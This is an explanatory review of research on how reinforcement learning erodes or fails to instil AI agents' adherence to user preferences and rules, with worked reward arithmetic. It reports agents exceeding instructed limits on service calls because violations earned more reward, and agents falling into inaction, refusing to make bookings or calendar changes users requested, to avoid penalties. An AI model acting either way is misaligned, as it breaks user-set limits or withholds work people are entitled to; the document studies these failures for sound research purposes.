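Adherence can erode only if it starts high. In UserVille, adherence to the JSON preference started at about 1.0, but in Li and Shi's practice tasks, the share of violation-free episodes started near zero and outcome-only training never raised it. Their experiment therefore shows that an outcome reward can fail to remove bad conduct, not that it can damage good conduct.

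A share that starts near zero has little room to fall, so it would hardly register any further decline. The number of violations per episode would be a better measure. For TerminalBench, Li and Shi give that number only after training, so the 3.71 violations could be more or fewer than the starting model committed. With so few successes, many groups probably contained only failures and taught the model nothing, in which case the outcome-only agent may have changed little. (This is an inference from the success rate.)

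Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, did observe an increase in violations, on tasks where they increased the reward. The instructions set a limit, for example on how many calls the agent could make to an external service. Calls beyond the limit still completed more work, and the reward measured completed work. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on this reward with GRPO. Violations that earned more reward than any compliant strategy became more frequent, and some appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict between the limit and the reward, the rate of these violations on one task reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

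Shen also trained agents with a penalty of 1 for any rollout that contained a violation. With this penalty, compliance and task performance could improve together, but it only partly reversed the behavior of agents that had already learned to violate the limits. In theory, the penalty has to exceed the reward advantage of the best violating strategy over the best compliant one, the same condition as in the example with two violating successes.

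Shen's agents had a reason to break the rules, because extra service calls earned extra reward. As far as the description of UserVille shows, an agent earns nothing extra by asking its questions in plain text. Li and Shi's rules are closer to the JSON preference, since breaking them earns nothing extra either, but their agents were not in the habit of following them before training. Neither paper therefore explains the fall from 1.0 to 0.3.

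### The inaction trap

A penalty for breaking rules can fail even when the agent's compliance score is high, because the agent can comply by doing nothing. If each violation subtracts 0.1 from the agent's score and there is no other reward, an agent that does nothing scores 0, the best possible result. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

One RLVP experiment trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to prove theorems using the proof checker Lean. When the only signal was a penalty for tactics (single proof steps) that produced errors, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The model could avoid errors by not attempting the proof. Three signals without penalties kept the model working in every run, including one that was easy to game. A penalty combined with a credit for progress failed in two runs and reached full success in the third. The error penalty was unusually harsh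 because failed attempts are a normal part of looking for a proof.

An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, but that reason is weak if success is rare. The TerminalBench averages illustrate this. With a cost of 0.1 per violation, the behaviour of the outcome-only agent would score 0.122 − 0.371 = −0.249, which is worse than doing nothing. The behaviour of the agent trained with penalties would score 0.097 − 0.066 = 0.031, slightly better than doing nothing. An agent that starts with many violations could therefore reach inaction before it discovers how to work cleanly. (The cost of 0.1 is illustrative, and RLVP does not add its signals this simply.)

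Li and Shi saw the same problem again on an airline customer-service task based on τ-bench, a benchmark with a simulated customer. When they applied general rules that had no bearing on the reward, such as reading before writing, the agent soon stopped making the risky calls that the tasks required. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this problem, but on average they did not perform better than the outcome reward alone.

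This result fits poorly with the paper's main claim, because RLVP is supposed to teach outcome-neutral rules, which have no bearing on the reward, without harming task performance. In an appendix, Li and Shi conclude that their method produces large gains when following the rules is part of solving the task, and can lead to degenerate behaviour when it is not. The practice tasks may have been ones where following the rules helped. A format preference does not help in this way, because JSON brackets do not help to fix a bug. An agent that loses reward for questions in plain text could also avoid the penalty by asking no questions.

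Yu found the same problem on a related airline benchmark. After training on examples of rule violations, one agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It still passed 31.7% of the tests, down from 40.0% before this training step. Because it had no violations, measuring only the violation rate would have missed both the inaction and the lower pass rate.

Avoidance can also be partial. In Yu's main experiment, on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the tool output, violations fell from 37.2% to 10.3% and overall task success did not fall. But on the travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success dropped from 64.3% to zero in one run, because the agent stopped creating calendar events, including ones the user asked for. This happened even though all of Yu's positive examples were successful as well as compliant, so rewarding success did not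 fully prevent avoidance.

Penalties in other fields have had similar results. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how penalties on long answers under GRPO can make the length and accuracy of a model's solutions collapse. The penalty is not always the only problem, though. In *Discrete Action Space as a Prerequisite for GRPO Convergence* (2026), a model that controlled a drone under a penalty for jerky movement ended up giving a zero command every time. Removing the penalty prevented this collapse, but the model still did not learn to fly.

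### The four design rules

Li and Shi draw four rules for developers from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can detect, and never the mere lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason for the agent to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent can reach the compliant action during training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

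The evidence for the two claims is uneven. Li and Shi argue for the first on the grounds that the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. The theorem-proving runs support the second.

For the third, they removed parts of the recipe and trained five times in each setting. The full recipe consistently produced agents that solved the tasks and followed the rules, but versions without the credit or the demonstrations did not. Removing the credit also made learning slower and less stable. A penalty makes the bad action less likely but doesn't determine what the agent does instead, and the agent may do nothing.

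To test the first half of the fourth rule, Li and Shi built a task with a hidden precondition. Writing to a protected file worked only if the agent had first read an access-control file and requested access, but the environment reported success either way. The starting model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero, because reward can reinforce an action only after the model has tried it. After one demonstration, the agent succeeded on all the held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues point to the same limit for written constraints.

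For the second half, Li and Shi replaced the rule engine with a critic, a copy of the agent's 1.7-billion-parameter model that checked for violations. It caught every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct.

| Source of the penalty | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |

Li and Shi blame the few false accusations for the critic's failure, since a frozen version of the critic did no better. The success figures don't support their claim that the rule engine was "decisive" in every run. A mean of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs is what one complete success and two complete failures would give.

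The fourth rule excludes many user preferences, including most of those that UserVille leaves to an LLM judge. However, this experiment had a very small model check its own work, so it does not show that a separate, stronger judge would fail.

A program that checks a rule can also encode it incorrectly. In Yu's training data, the rule check flagged violations in 71 successful rollouts, but in 26 of them the flagged action was the change the user had requested. Yu recommends first running the check on the untrained model's rollouts to see whether it rejects legitimate work. This test also shows whether the check is needed. On the airline benchmark, 95 to 99% of successful rollouts already followed the rules, so filtering them for compliance added little to the success signal.

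### Model size, tasks and authorship

The main results on rules come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, on tasks that Li and Shi designed to resemble the work of a phone agent. They have not published a test on live calls. Their strongest result on an established benchmark is from TerminalBench, where the agents rarely succeeded. They wrote most of the rules by hand, and a developer who wanted to cover many users' wishes this way would need a rule for each wish. In one set of file tasks, though, three general rules based on the type of tool worked almost as well as the handwritten ones.

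Li has a commercial interest in the subject. His 2025 slides *Agent 的两朵乌云* ("Two dark clouds over agents") list him as co-founder and chief scientist of Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. According to the acknowledgements in *RLVP*, a coding agent, Claude Code, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, while the two authors directed and reviewed the work by voice. The paper has some inconsistencies that closer editing might have caught. For example, the main chart of the practice tasks gives three training runs in its title and five in its caption.

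Li and Shi disclose that their results vary between runs. In a single early theorem-proving run, their method learned 2.4 times as fast as outcome-only training, but the advantage reversed when they repeated the run with identical settings. They discarded the result and reported five runs per setting, which showed a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

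## Why adherence decays, and why a format preference can fall suddenly

In every experiment so far, the training reward left something out, but adherence did not fall in all of them.

| Experiment | Missing from the reward | Change in adherence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | preferences about questions | JSON adherence fell from about 1.0 to about 0.3 | agent with tools and a simulated user |
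| DeepSeek-AI | language of the reasoning | fell gradually | single responses |
| Fu and colleagues | written constraints | fell clearly in one of four models, from a low level | single responses |
| Wei and colleagues | written constraints | average rose, but fewer prompts had any success in 32 tries | single responses |
| Li and Shi | rules of conduct | started near zero and did not improve | agent with tools |
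| Shen | limits on the agent's actions | fell where violations earned extra reward | agent with tools |

Only the UserVille result shows an interactive agent losing a habit of following its user's preference, and it is a single curve from one training run. As in the mathematics experiments, the training prompts never asked for the behavior being tested. They stated 12 preferences, and JSON was one of eight others that Sun and colleagues used only for testing. The fall in adherence must therefore be a side effect of what the agent learned on those prompts.

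It is also unclear which reward produced the curve. Sun and colleagues say that the run lacked the preference reward, and conclude that training only for task success harms adherence. But UserVille also has a reward for the quality of the agent's questions, which this run may have kept. If so, the agent was not trained only for task success, and the question reward could have shaped how it worded its questions.

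### How reward changes the odds of complying

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as repeated reweighting. The model samples rollouts that already have a reasonable probability, and training shifts probability towards those with higher rewards. We can derive what happens to adherence on a single prompt from this description alone.

Let p be the probability that the model complies with the preference. The odds of complying are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

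1. A training step multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(η × reward), where η is a small step size. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
2. Before rescaling, this multiplies the total probability of the complying rollouts by their average value of exp(η × reward). The same applies to the violating rollouts.
3. Dividing the first total by the second gives the new odds. The rescaling cancels out.
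4. For small η, exp(η × reward) is close to 1 + η × reward. Taking logarithms then gives the result:

change in log-odds ≈ η × (average reward when complying − average reward when violating)

The formula also applies to GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean reward lowers both averages by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. Dividing by the standard deviation only changes the step size.

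If complying and violating rollouts earn the same average reward, the formula predicts no systematic change in adherence, though adherence can still change by chance. At 99% adherence, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no violation, so they provide no comparison between the two kinds of rollout. Most of the remaining groups contain one violating rollout, which training reinforces or discourages depending on whether it solved the task.

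Training on other prompts can also change adherence. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves one session can change how the model words a question in another. The formula leaves this out because it treats each prompt separately.

If complying rollouts earn slightly less on average, adherence declines steadily. With average rewards of 0.50 for JSON questions and 0.52 for plain ones, and η set to 1, the log-odds of complying fall by 0.02 per step. The difference may be too small to notice in any one batch, but it always favors plain questions.

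Actual training departs from this simple model. If a single parameter controlled the log-odds and training followed the plain gradient, the change in the log-odds would include an extra factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A model that almost always complies rarely produces a violation for training to reinforce, so its adherence changes slowly at first.

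### A steady decline that looks sudden

Adherence is a probability, and equal changes in its log-odds do not produce equal changes in the probability. Suppose a model's adherence starts at 0.99 and its log-odds fall by 0.05 at every training step.

| Training step | Log-odds | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 3.35 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 2.10 | 0.89 |
| 75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 92 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
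| 109 | −0.85 | 0.30 |

Adherence falls by about 2 points in the first 25 steps, a drop that a test on 100 sessions could easily miss. It then falls by 40 points between steps 75 and 109. The decline would look sudden on a chart, even though the cause is the same at every step.

The extra factor of p(1 − p) makes the fall look even more abrupt. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 then takes 86% of the time needed to reach 0.30, compared with 46% in the table.

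The timing also depends on the starting value, which is hard to measure. A model that starts at 0.999 reaches 0.50 at step 138 instead of step 92, but a test on 100 sessions could hardly distinguish the two models at the start.

These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to the published curve. The same rule would put adherence below 0.01 at step 200, where training in UserVille ended, but the reported score fell only to about 0.30. The average score on the eight held-out preferences also rose at first and declined only after about 100 steps. A constant loss of log-odds cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, so either training's effect on adherence must have changed over time, or different preferences must have moved in different directions.

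The illustration shows that a sudden drop is weak evidence of a sudden cause. A developer could notice a slow decline early by recording the probability the model assigns to a compliant opening, such as a curly bracket. In the example, the log-odds of that opening fall as much in the first 25 steps as in any later 25.

### Explanations of the fall in JSON adherence

Several explanations fit the published curve, and more than one may be correct. All are conjectures about the JSON case, although other experiments support some of them.

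Plain prose may earn slightly more task reward than JSON, perhaps because brackets and labels make a question a little harder to write, or because the user simulator answers plain questions more helpfully. But in UserVille this advantage could not have directly reduced the agent's use of JSON when asked for it, because training never compared the two formats on a prompt that asked for JSON.

The agent may also have learned to give less weight to stated preferences in general. One of the 12 training preferences is for no questions at all. Since the prompts were vague, an agent that asked anyway could obtain useful information and earn more task reward. But following some other preferences, such as the one for multiple-choice questions, increased the task reward, so the net effect is hard to predict. If the agent did learn to give preferences less weight, adherence to most held-out preferences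 should fall together. The decline in their average score is consistent with this, but Sun and colleagues show an individual curve only for JSON.

The agent may instead have learned one style of asking and used it everywhere. Before training, it asked about 0.5 questions per session, so it had a lot to learn about when and how to ask. Its question in the bug report session is typical of what it learned, a long prose sentence that describes what the agent has tried and then asks for the missing detail. If this style works on many training prompts, the agent could use it even when a prompt asks for JSON. Adherence should then fall more for held-out preferences that conflict with the style, such as avoiding commas, than for those that suit it, such as quoting code.

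If the reward for good questions strengthens such a style, adherence should be lower with that reward than without it. Sun and colleagues trained agents both ways and got mixed results. On the software task, average adherence to all 20 preferences fell by 11.64 points with the task reward alone and by 21.82 points when they added the reward for good questions. On a second task, web research, it fell by 16.55 points with the task reward alone and by 9.28 points with both rewards.

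Distance from the instruction may also lower adherence. The preference is at the start of the session, and the question may come many turns later. In the bug report session, 14 turns came before it. Fu and colleagues found that repeating a constraint just before the final answer raised compliance. Distance alone could explain low adherence, but it would explain a fall during training only if sessions grew longer before the first question or the model became more sensitive to distance.

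The first token may also help explain why a format preference can fall suddenly. A question wrapped in JSON has to start with a bracket, so the choice of first token largely settles the format. Wei and colleagues found that training changed the first token of a response most, and that even an unlikely opening could become the dominant one. They measured the start of whole responses, though, so the result may not apply to a question that an agent writes in the middle of a session.

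A low sampling temperature can make the drop even steeper. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds of a two-way choice are double what they are at 1. In the earlier example, adherence would then drop from 0.98 to 0.15 between steps 50 and 109, instead of from 0.89 to 0.30.

Finally, the scoring may exaggerate a small change. The LLM judge scores a question 1 if it is wrapped in JSON and 0 otherwise. If an agent starts adding a short introduction before valid JSON, its score could fall from 1 to 0, although a user might consider this a minor lapse.

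Compliance also depends on how many questions the agent asks because, judging from the reward formula, a single violating question makes the whole session non-compliant. In a preliminary experiment, agents without rewards or penalties for question quality asked an average of 4.65 questions per session. At that rate, an agent that wrote 77% of its questions in JSON would comply fully in only about 30% of sessions, assuming each question failed independently. With the question rewards, the average was 1.10, so this effect would be small. The size of the effect in the JSON run therefore depends on which rewards that run used.

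Sun and colleagues also calculate adherence only from sessions in which the agent asks at least one question, so training can change the score by changing which sessions count. When they trained with the task, question and preference rewards together, the share of software sessions with a question rose from about 50% to 100%. If the share rose by the same amount in the JSON run, and every newly counted session violated the preference while the original ones still complied, the score would fall only to 0.50. Under these assumptions, the change in which sessions count cannot alone explain a score of 0.30.

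The first token and the scoring help explain why adherence fell steeply, but not why it fell rather than rose. It could have fallen because prose earned more reward, because the agent learned to disregard preferences, or because a style spread.

### A naming rule that failed at step six

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct case of a rewarded style interfering with a format rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write small tools, each consisting of Python code and a JSON schema that describes how to call it. A tool works only if its schema names a function that exists in the code.

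The researchers logged how often the model broke this rule, along with the average reward from the format check and the tests of each tool.

| Training step | Function name missing from the code | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 1.363 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.809 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.026 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 2.043 |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.123 |
| 6 | 13.5% | 1.641 |
| 7 | 14.1% | 1.402 |

At step 6, the model began to write code with several plausible function names, while the schema named a function that did not exist. In one example, the schema referred to "find_lcm", but the code had no top-level function with that name. Tam and colleagues trace this to the use of helper functions. Between steps 3 and 5, tools that split their work into helpers tended to pass more tests and earn more reward. The model then used helpers more widely, and the name in the schema no longer matched any of them.

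This change was much faster than the slow decline in the earlier table. The training log has no naming errors among the 197 tools at step 5, so the true error rate was probably below 1.5%. A rise from 1.5% to 13.5% is a change of 2.3 log-odds in one step. The model had also been learning quickly before that, when its error rate fell by 1.2 log-odds between steps 1 and 2. When each update is large, adherence can fall suddenly without a long build-up.

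Tam and colleagues also blame their LLM judge, which halved the score of a tool with a missing function name when it should have given zero. This explanation conflicts with their description of the system, in which a tool with a missing name failed an automatic check that ended the rollout before the judge scored it. If so, the judge's partial credit could not have rewarded those tools, though it could still have encouraged the helper-function style in tools that passed the check.

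The researchers changed something else at the same point. After step 5, they replaced the model that tests the tools with a newer checkpoint. This is unlikely to explain the errors at step 6, because the name check does not use the testing model. The tools at step 6 also came from a policy that had been trained only on rewards from the old testing model. The replacement could have contributed to the further decline at step 7. (These are inferences from the order of events that Tam and colleagues describe.)

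The comparison with JSON is limited because the naming rule was part of the reward, so the training did not use a task-only reward. If anything, a preference that earns no reward should be easier to displace. The evidence that helper functions caused the failure also comes from inspecting only one run, and Tam and colleagues did not repeat the training without the reward for that style.

Average reward peaked one step before the failure. An average can rise while adherence to one rule falls, as long as other parts of the reward improve, so the researchers recommend logging each rule's violation rate separately, with an alert when it rises above a threshold.

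### Tests on saved checkpoints

A developer could test most of these explanations without further training by using checkpoints saved before, during and after the fall in the UserVille run.

| Test | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Start the same question once in JSON and once in prose, let both sessions finish and compare the task scores | prose scores higher | reward advantage for prose |
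| Measure adherence to each of the other 19 preferences | most fall together, including those that do not affect the wording of questions | learned disregard for preferences |
| Compare questions on prompts that state no preference | the wording becomes uniform as JSON adherence falls, and failed JSON questions use the same wording | spreading style |
| Add unrelated tool output between the instruction and the question | adherence falls more at later checkpoints | greater sensitivity to distance |
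| Supply the opening bracket and let the model continue | late checkpoints complete valid JSON | choice of first token |
| Score each question with a program and give partial credit | the new score falls slowly while the session score drops | all-or-nothing scoring |

Some of these changes would help almost any model, so an improvement may not reveal why the original failure occurred. For example, supplying a bracket makes JSON the natural continuation whatever the cause. If the model then completes the question correctly, the test shows only that it can still write JSON.

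A reminder just before the question has the same problem. If it restores adherence, it may have countered a loss of attention to the instruction or overcome a strong habit of writing prose. Adding unrelated text is a better test of distance, because the instruction stays the same.

Sun and colleagues report none of these tests. A second training run with a different random seed would also help, because a single curve cannot show whether the fall usually happens, or whether it usually happens at the same point.

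### Attributes that an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a general theory of what happens when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
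- The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually the robot can increase one only by reducing another.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

Their first theorem states that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final.

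This does not always leave the person worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem about when the loss can become arbitrarily large. It requires that, for any chosen level, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

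The paper illustrates the model with a content recommendation system. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6 (invented values), for a total of 18, and its proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If optimising the proxy first moves the system to 5, 5, 5 and 5, the total rises to 20. But continuing to optimise it eventually lowers the total to about 14.1, because the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two values are zero.

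For an agent, the attributes would be task success and adherence to a preference, with only task success in the reward. The theorem then predicts a decline in adherence only if the two compete. Writing a question in JSON takes a few extra tokens, and the agent can write up to 32,000 tokens in a session on the main software task, so any competition for space is slight. Even slight competition could eventually matter, because the theorem describes the result of complete optimisation. However, it does not give the time the decline takes, and 200 training steps are far from complete optimisation.

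The second theorem is less relevant to adherence. Adherence cannot fall below zero, so the harm from losing it is limited. The theorem better fits behavior with no such floor, such as an agent deleting more and more of a user's files.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. First, if the robot can hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, a higher proxy score always means higher utility. A KL penalty is a rough version of this. Second, a person can keep improving the outcome by revising the proxy regularly, if the robot changes the world slowly enough and does not waste resources.

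Another option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, that discuss limiting optimisation as a response to faulty objectives. One simple way to limit it for an agent is to stop training early. In UserVille, average adherence to held-out preferences began to fall only after about 100 of the 200 steps, so an earlier checkpoint might have followed them better, possibly with lower task success.

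### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, which seems to conflict with a collapse in adherence. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or fine-tuning on written solutions to the same prompts. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and used no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept almost all their earlier benchmark scores, while the fine-tuned models lost much more.

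In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attribute it to on-policy data, meaning text the model writes during training. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their experiments. The exception was Llama models trained on IFEval.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, calculated on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classification experiment and 71% in language models. The training method itself mattered less. When they fine-tuned the small model on labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

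These findings make it unlikely that task-only reinforcement learning damages every earlier habit equally. But they compare two training methods, and the one that causes less forgetting can still make a model forget something important. The language-model results are also averages over six benchmarks, of which only IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. A 12-point drop in IFEval alone would lower the average by only 2 points. None of the benchmarks involves a long session with a user.

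In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, whether reinforcement learning forgot less than fine-tuning depended on how the model's behaviour was distributed. They represented that behaviour as a curve that had to move towards a new target. When the curve had only one peak, the reinforcement learning version forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour, compared with 0.64 for the fine-tuning version. When the curve had separate peaks for old and new behaviour, reinforcement learning forgot less. If asking in JSON and asking in prose depend on the same learned routine, the case with one peak may be the closer comparison, but nobody has tested this for the UserVille agent.

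Shenfeld and colleagues prove in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the successful policy closest to the original model. For a single prompt, if the model can represent any policy, this policy drops the original model's failed rollouts and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions.

This puts a limit on how far adherence can fall. Suppose the original model complies in 99% of rollouts and solves the task in 40%. Even if every violating rollout succeeds, violations make up at most 0.01 / 0.40, or 2.5%, of the successful rollouts. Adherence after training would be at least 97.5%. (The calculation follows from the theorem, but the success rate is invented.)

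A fall to 0.3 means the UserVille run did not meet all of these conditions. For example, the main software task gave partial credit, and a neural network cannot adjust each rollout separately. The most important difference is probably that no training prompt asked for JSON. The theorem covers the training prompts, and a model can stay close to its original behaviour on those while changing more on others.

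Shenfeld and colleagues' measure could help test this. A developer could calculate the KL divergence on the training prompts at each checkpoint and compare it with JSON adherence. If the divergence was large when adherence fell, the loss would fit the general pattern of forgetting. If the divergence stayed small, a specific cause would be more likely, such as a new style of asking questions that displaced the JSON format.

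## The three-part reward used in UserVille

Sun and colleagues prevented the loss of adherence by adding a preference reward to the training. Average adherence to all 20 preferences on the software task then rose from 69% to 89%, whereas a run with everything except the preference reward ended at 47%. In the full version, each rollout earns the sum of three terms:

1. **Task reward.** This lies between 0 and 1. The main software task uses the F1 score, so partial credit is common. The web research task gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
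2. **Question reward.** The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy to answer. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort question.
3. **Preference reward.** The agent gains 0.05 for full compliance with the user's preference. Violations carry a penalty that depends on the preference.

The total is then clipped, which means that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. (This is separate from the clipping of model updates in GRPO.)

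A low-effort question asks for information that is missing from the request and that the user can easily supply. A medium-effort question is one the user cannot answer, and a high-effort question is one the user would find difficult to answer. The smaller penalty for unanswerable questions makes sense if a user can dismiss them with "I don't know", whereas a difficult question takes work to answer.

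The 0.05 bonus for easy questions applies once per session. If it applied to every question, an agent could earn as much from 20 trivial questions as from solving the task.

A good question can also raise the task reward, usually by more than the bonus. Agents that could not ask questions reached an F1 score of 64.50 with precise requests but only 44.11 with vague ones. Having the missing details therefore added about 0.20 to the task reward, four times the bonus, though one question may recover only some of them.

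### Scoring functions for three preferences

A program checks the first preference below, and an LLM judge checks the other two.

| Preference | Check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| no questions at all | program counts the turns with a question | 1 if there are any |
| one question at a time | judge gives 1 if the agent asks only one question, otherwise 0 | 0.5 for each 0 |
| concise questions | judge gives 1 for one short sentence, otherwise 0 | 0.1 for each 0 |

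The penalties for the two judged preferences add up. An agent that sends three messages with several questions each would lose 1.5 if its user wanted one question at a time. (This assumes that the counter in the published scoring function records every question that the judge scored 0, as its name suggests.)

The size of the penalty affects whether the agent can gain from a violation. Suppose the user wants no questions, and the agent would score 0.44 without further information and 0.64 with it. Staying silent earns at least 0.49, including the compliance bonus. Asking one easy question gives 0.64 + 0.05 − 1, which is negative and becomes 0, so the agent does better by staying silent.

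When a user wants concise questions, a long question lowers the reward by 0.1 and loses the compliance bonus of 0.05. This total loss of 0.15 is less than the 0.20 that the information adds. If the agent could get the information only by asking a long question, it would receive a higher reward for violating the preference than for not asking. A shorter question that gets the same answer would still receive the highest reward.

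Several of the 12 training preferences conflict. One user wants no questions, while another wants at least three and penalises the agent by 1 for each missing question. Some users want concise questions and others want detailed ones. No single way of asking can earn the full reward in every session, so the agent has to use the preference stated in the prompt.

The JSON preference also has a listed penalty of 0.5 for each question in the wrong format, but training never applied it because JSON was one of the eight held-out preferences.

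### Totals after clipping

The table shows six sessions in which all questions are easy to answer. In three of them, the agent violates a preference once and receives a penalty of 0.5.

| Task reward | Preference | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | followed | 1.10 | 1 |
| 1 | violated | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | followed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | violated | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | followed | 0.10 | 0.10 |
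| 0 | violated | −0.45 | 0 |

The violation lowers the reward by 0.45 when the agent solves the task and by 0.55 when it half solves it, but by only 0.10 when it fails. Further violations in a failed session do not lower the reward further, because the total is already 0.

The reward is clipped to a maximum of 1, which a fully solved task earns without the bonuses. The bonuses therefore matter only if the task score is below 1 or there is a penalty to offset.

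Failed sessions are common on the web research task, where the trained agent answered about 27% of the questions correctly. In most of these failed sessions, a single violation could lower the reward by at most 0.10. Adherence rose by 12 points on that task and by 20 on the software task, where partial credit gives more sessions a task score above 0. This is consistent with smaller penalties leading to smaller gains in adherence, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

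If every rollout in a group fails, a difference of 0.10 still gives a full-strength signal, as the small penalty did in the RLVP example. The signal is weak only when the same group also contains successes. Take four rollouts for a user who wants one question at a time:

| Rollout | Task | Questions at a time | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | one | 1.00 | +1.48 |
| B | solved | two | 0.55 | +0.35 |
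| C | failed | one | 0.10 | −0.79 |
| D | failed | two | 0 | −1.04 |

The advantages for following the preference no longer cancel out, as they did with a task-only reward. The two compliant rollouts have a combined advantage of +0.69 and the two violating ones have −0.69, so training favours the preference, although it still reinforces B for solving the task. Without clipping, the combined advantages would be +0.96 and −0.96, so clipping weakens the preference signal in this group by more than a quarter.

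### Whether the group mean uses clipped rewards

These advantages are correct only if the mean and standard deviation also come from the clipped rewards. If they came from the unclipped sums, training could reinforce bad rollouts. Suppose four rollouts all fail, three with one violation and one with two. Their sums are −0.45, −0.45, −0.45 and −0.95, and clipping turns all four rewards into 0. The mean of the unclipped sums is −0.575, so a reward of 0 would be above average, and all four rollouts would receive an advantage of about +2.7. If the mean comes from the clipped rewards, all four advantages are 0.

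Sun and colleagues trained with verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. Its standard GRPO function receives one score per rollout and computes the mean and standard deviation from those scores. If the reward is clipped before it reaches this function, the scores, mean and standard deviation are all based on clipped values, and the problem does not arise.

That describes the library's default, which a project can change. The experiment's repository, *PPP-Agent* by Sun, Zhou and colleagues, keeps its training code in a separate script, train_ppp.py. A developer who wants to reuse the reward should check that script to see where the clipping takes place.

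When verl computes the standard deviation, it divides by one less than the number of rollouts, so every advantage in a group of eight is about 6% smaller than if it divided by eight.

### Tests of the question coefficients

In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues tested the question reward with and without its two parts.

| Setting | Questions per session | Good questions | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
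| no bonus, no penalties | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, which fell from 2.26 per session to 0.08, but they also removed about 70% of the good ones. An agent cannot be certain how the user will react to a question, so when bad questions are penalized, the safe choice is often not to ask.

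The bonus was only 0.05, but adding it brought back some of the good questions, which rose from 0.72 to 1.02 per session, while bad ones stayed at 0.08. This agrees with Li and Shi's advice to pair each penalty with a credit for the right action.

The tests compare settings with a part switched on or off, so they do not show whether other penalties, such as 0.2 and 0.3, would have worked better than 0.1 and 0.5. They also give no results for task success or preference adherence and do not cover the penalties in the preference reward. The preference values of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore have less direct support than the question coefficients, even though they matter more for adherence.

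### Effects of each term on the other goals

The question reward and the preference reward can interfere with each other. Sun and colleagues measure question quality by the share of sessions that take little effort from the user. On the software task, this share was 44% before training.

An agent trained with only the task and preference rewards reached 94% adherence, but its low-effort share fell to 38%. With only the task and question rewards, the low-effort share reached 87% but adherence fell to 47%. With all three rewards, the agent reached 76% on question quality and 89% on adherence, slightly worse on each measure than the run that focused on it.

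Part of this conflict comes from the preferences themselves. When a user wants at least three questions, the agent has at least three chances to ask a bad one. If 93% of the agent's questions are good, and each is good independently of the others, only about 80% of three-question sessions will have no bad questions.

Neither reward appears to reduce task success much. The full method scored 56.26 on the software task, compared with 56.77 for training on the task reward alone, and about one point higher on web research. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real effect.

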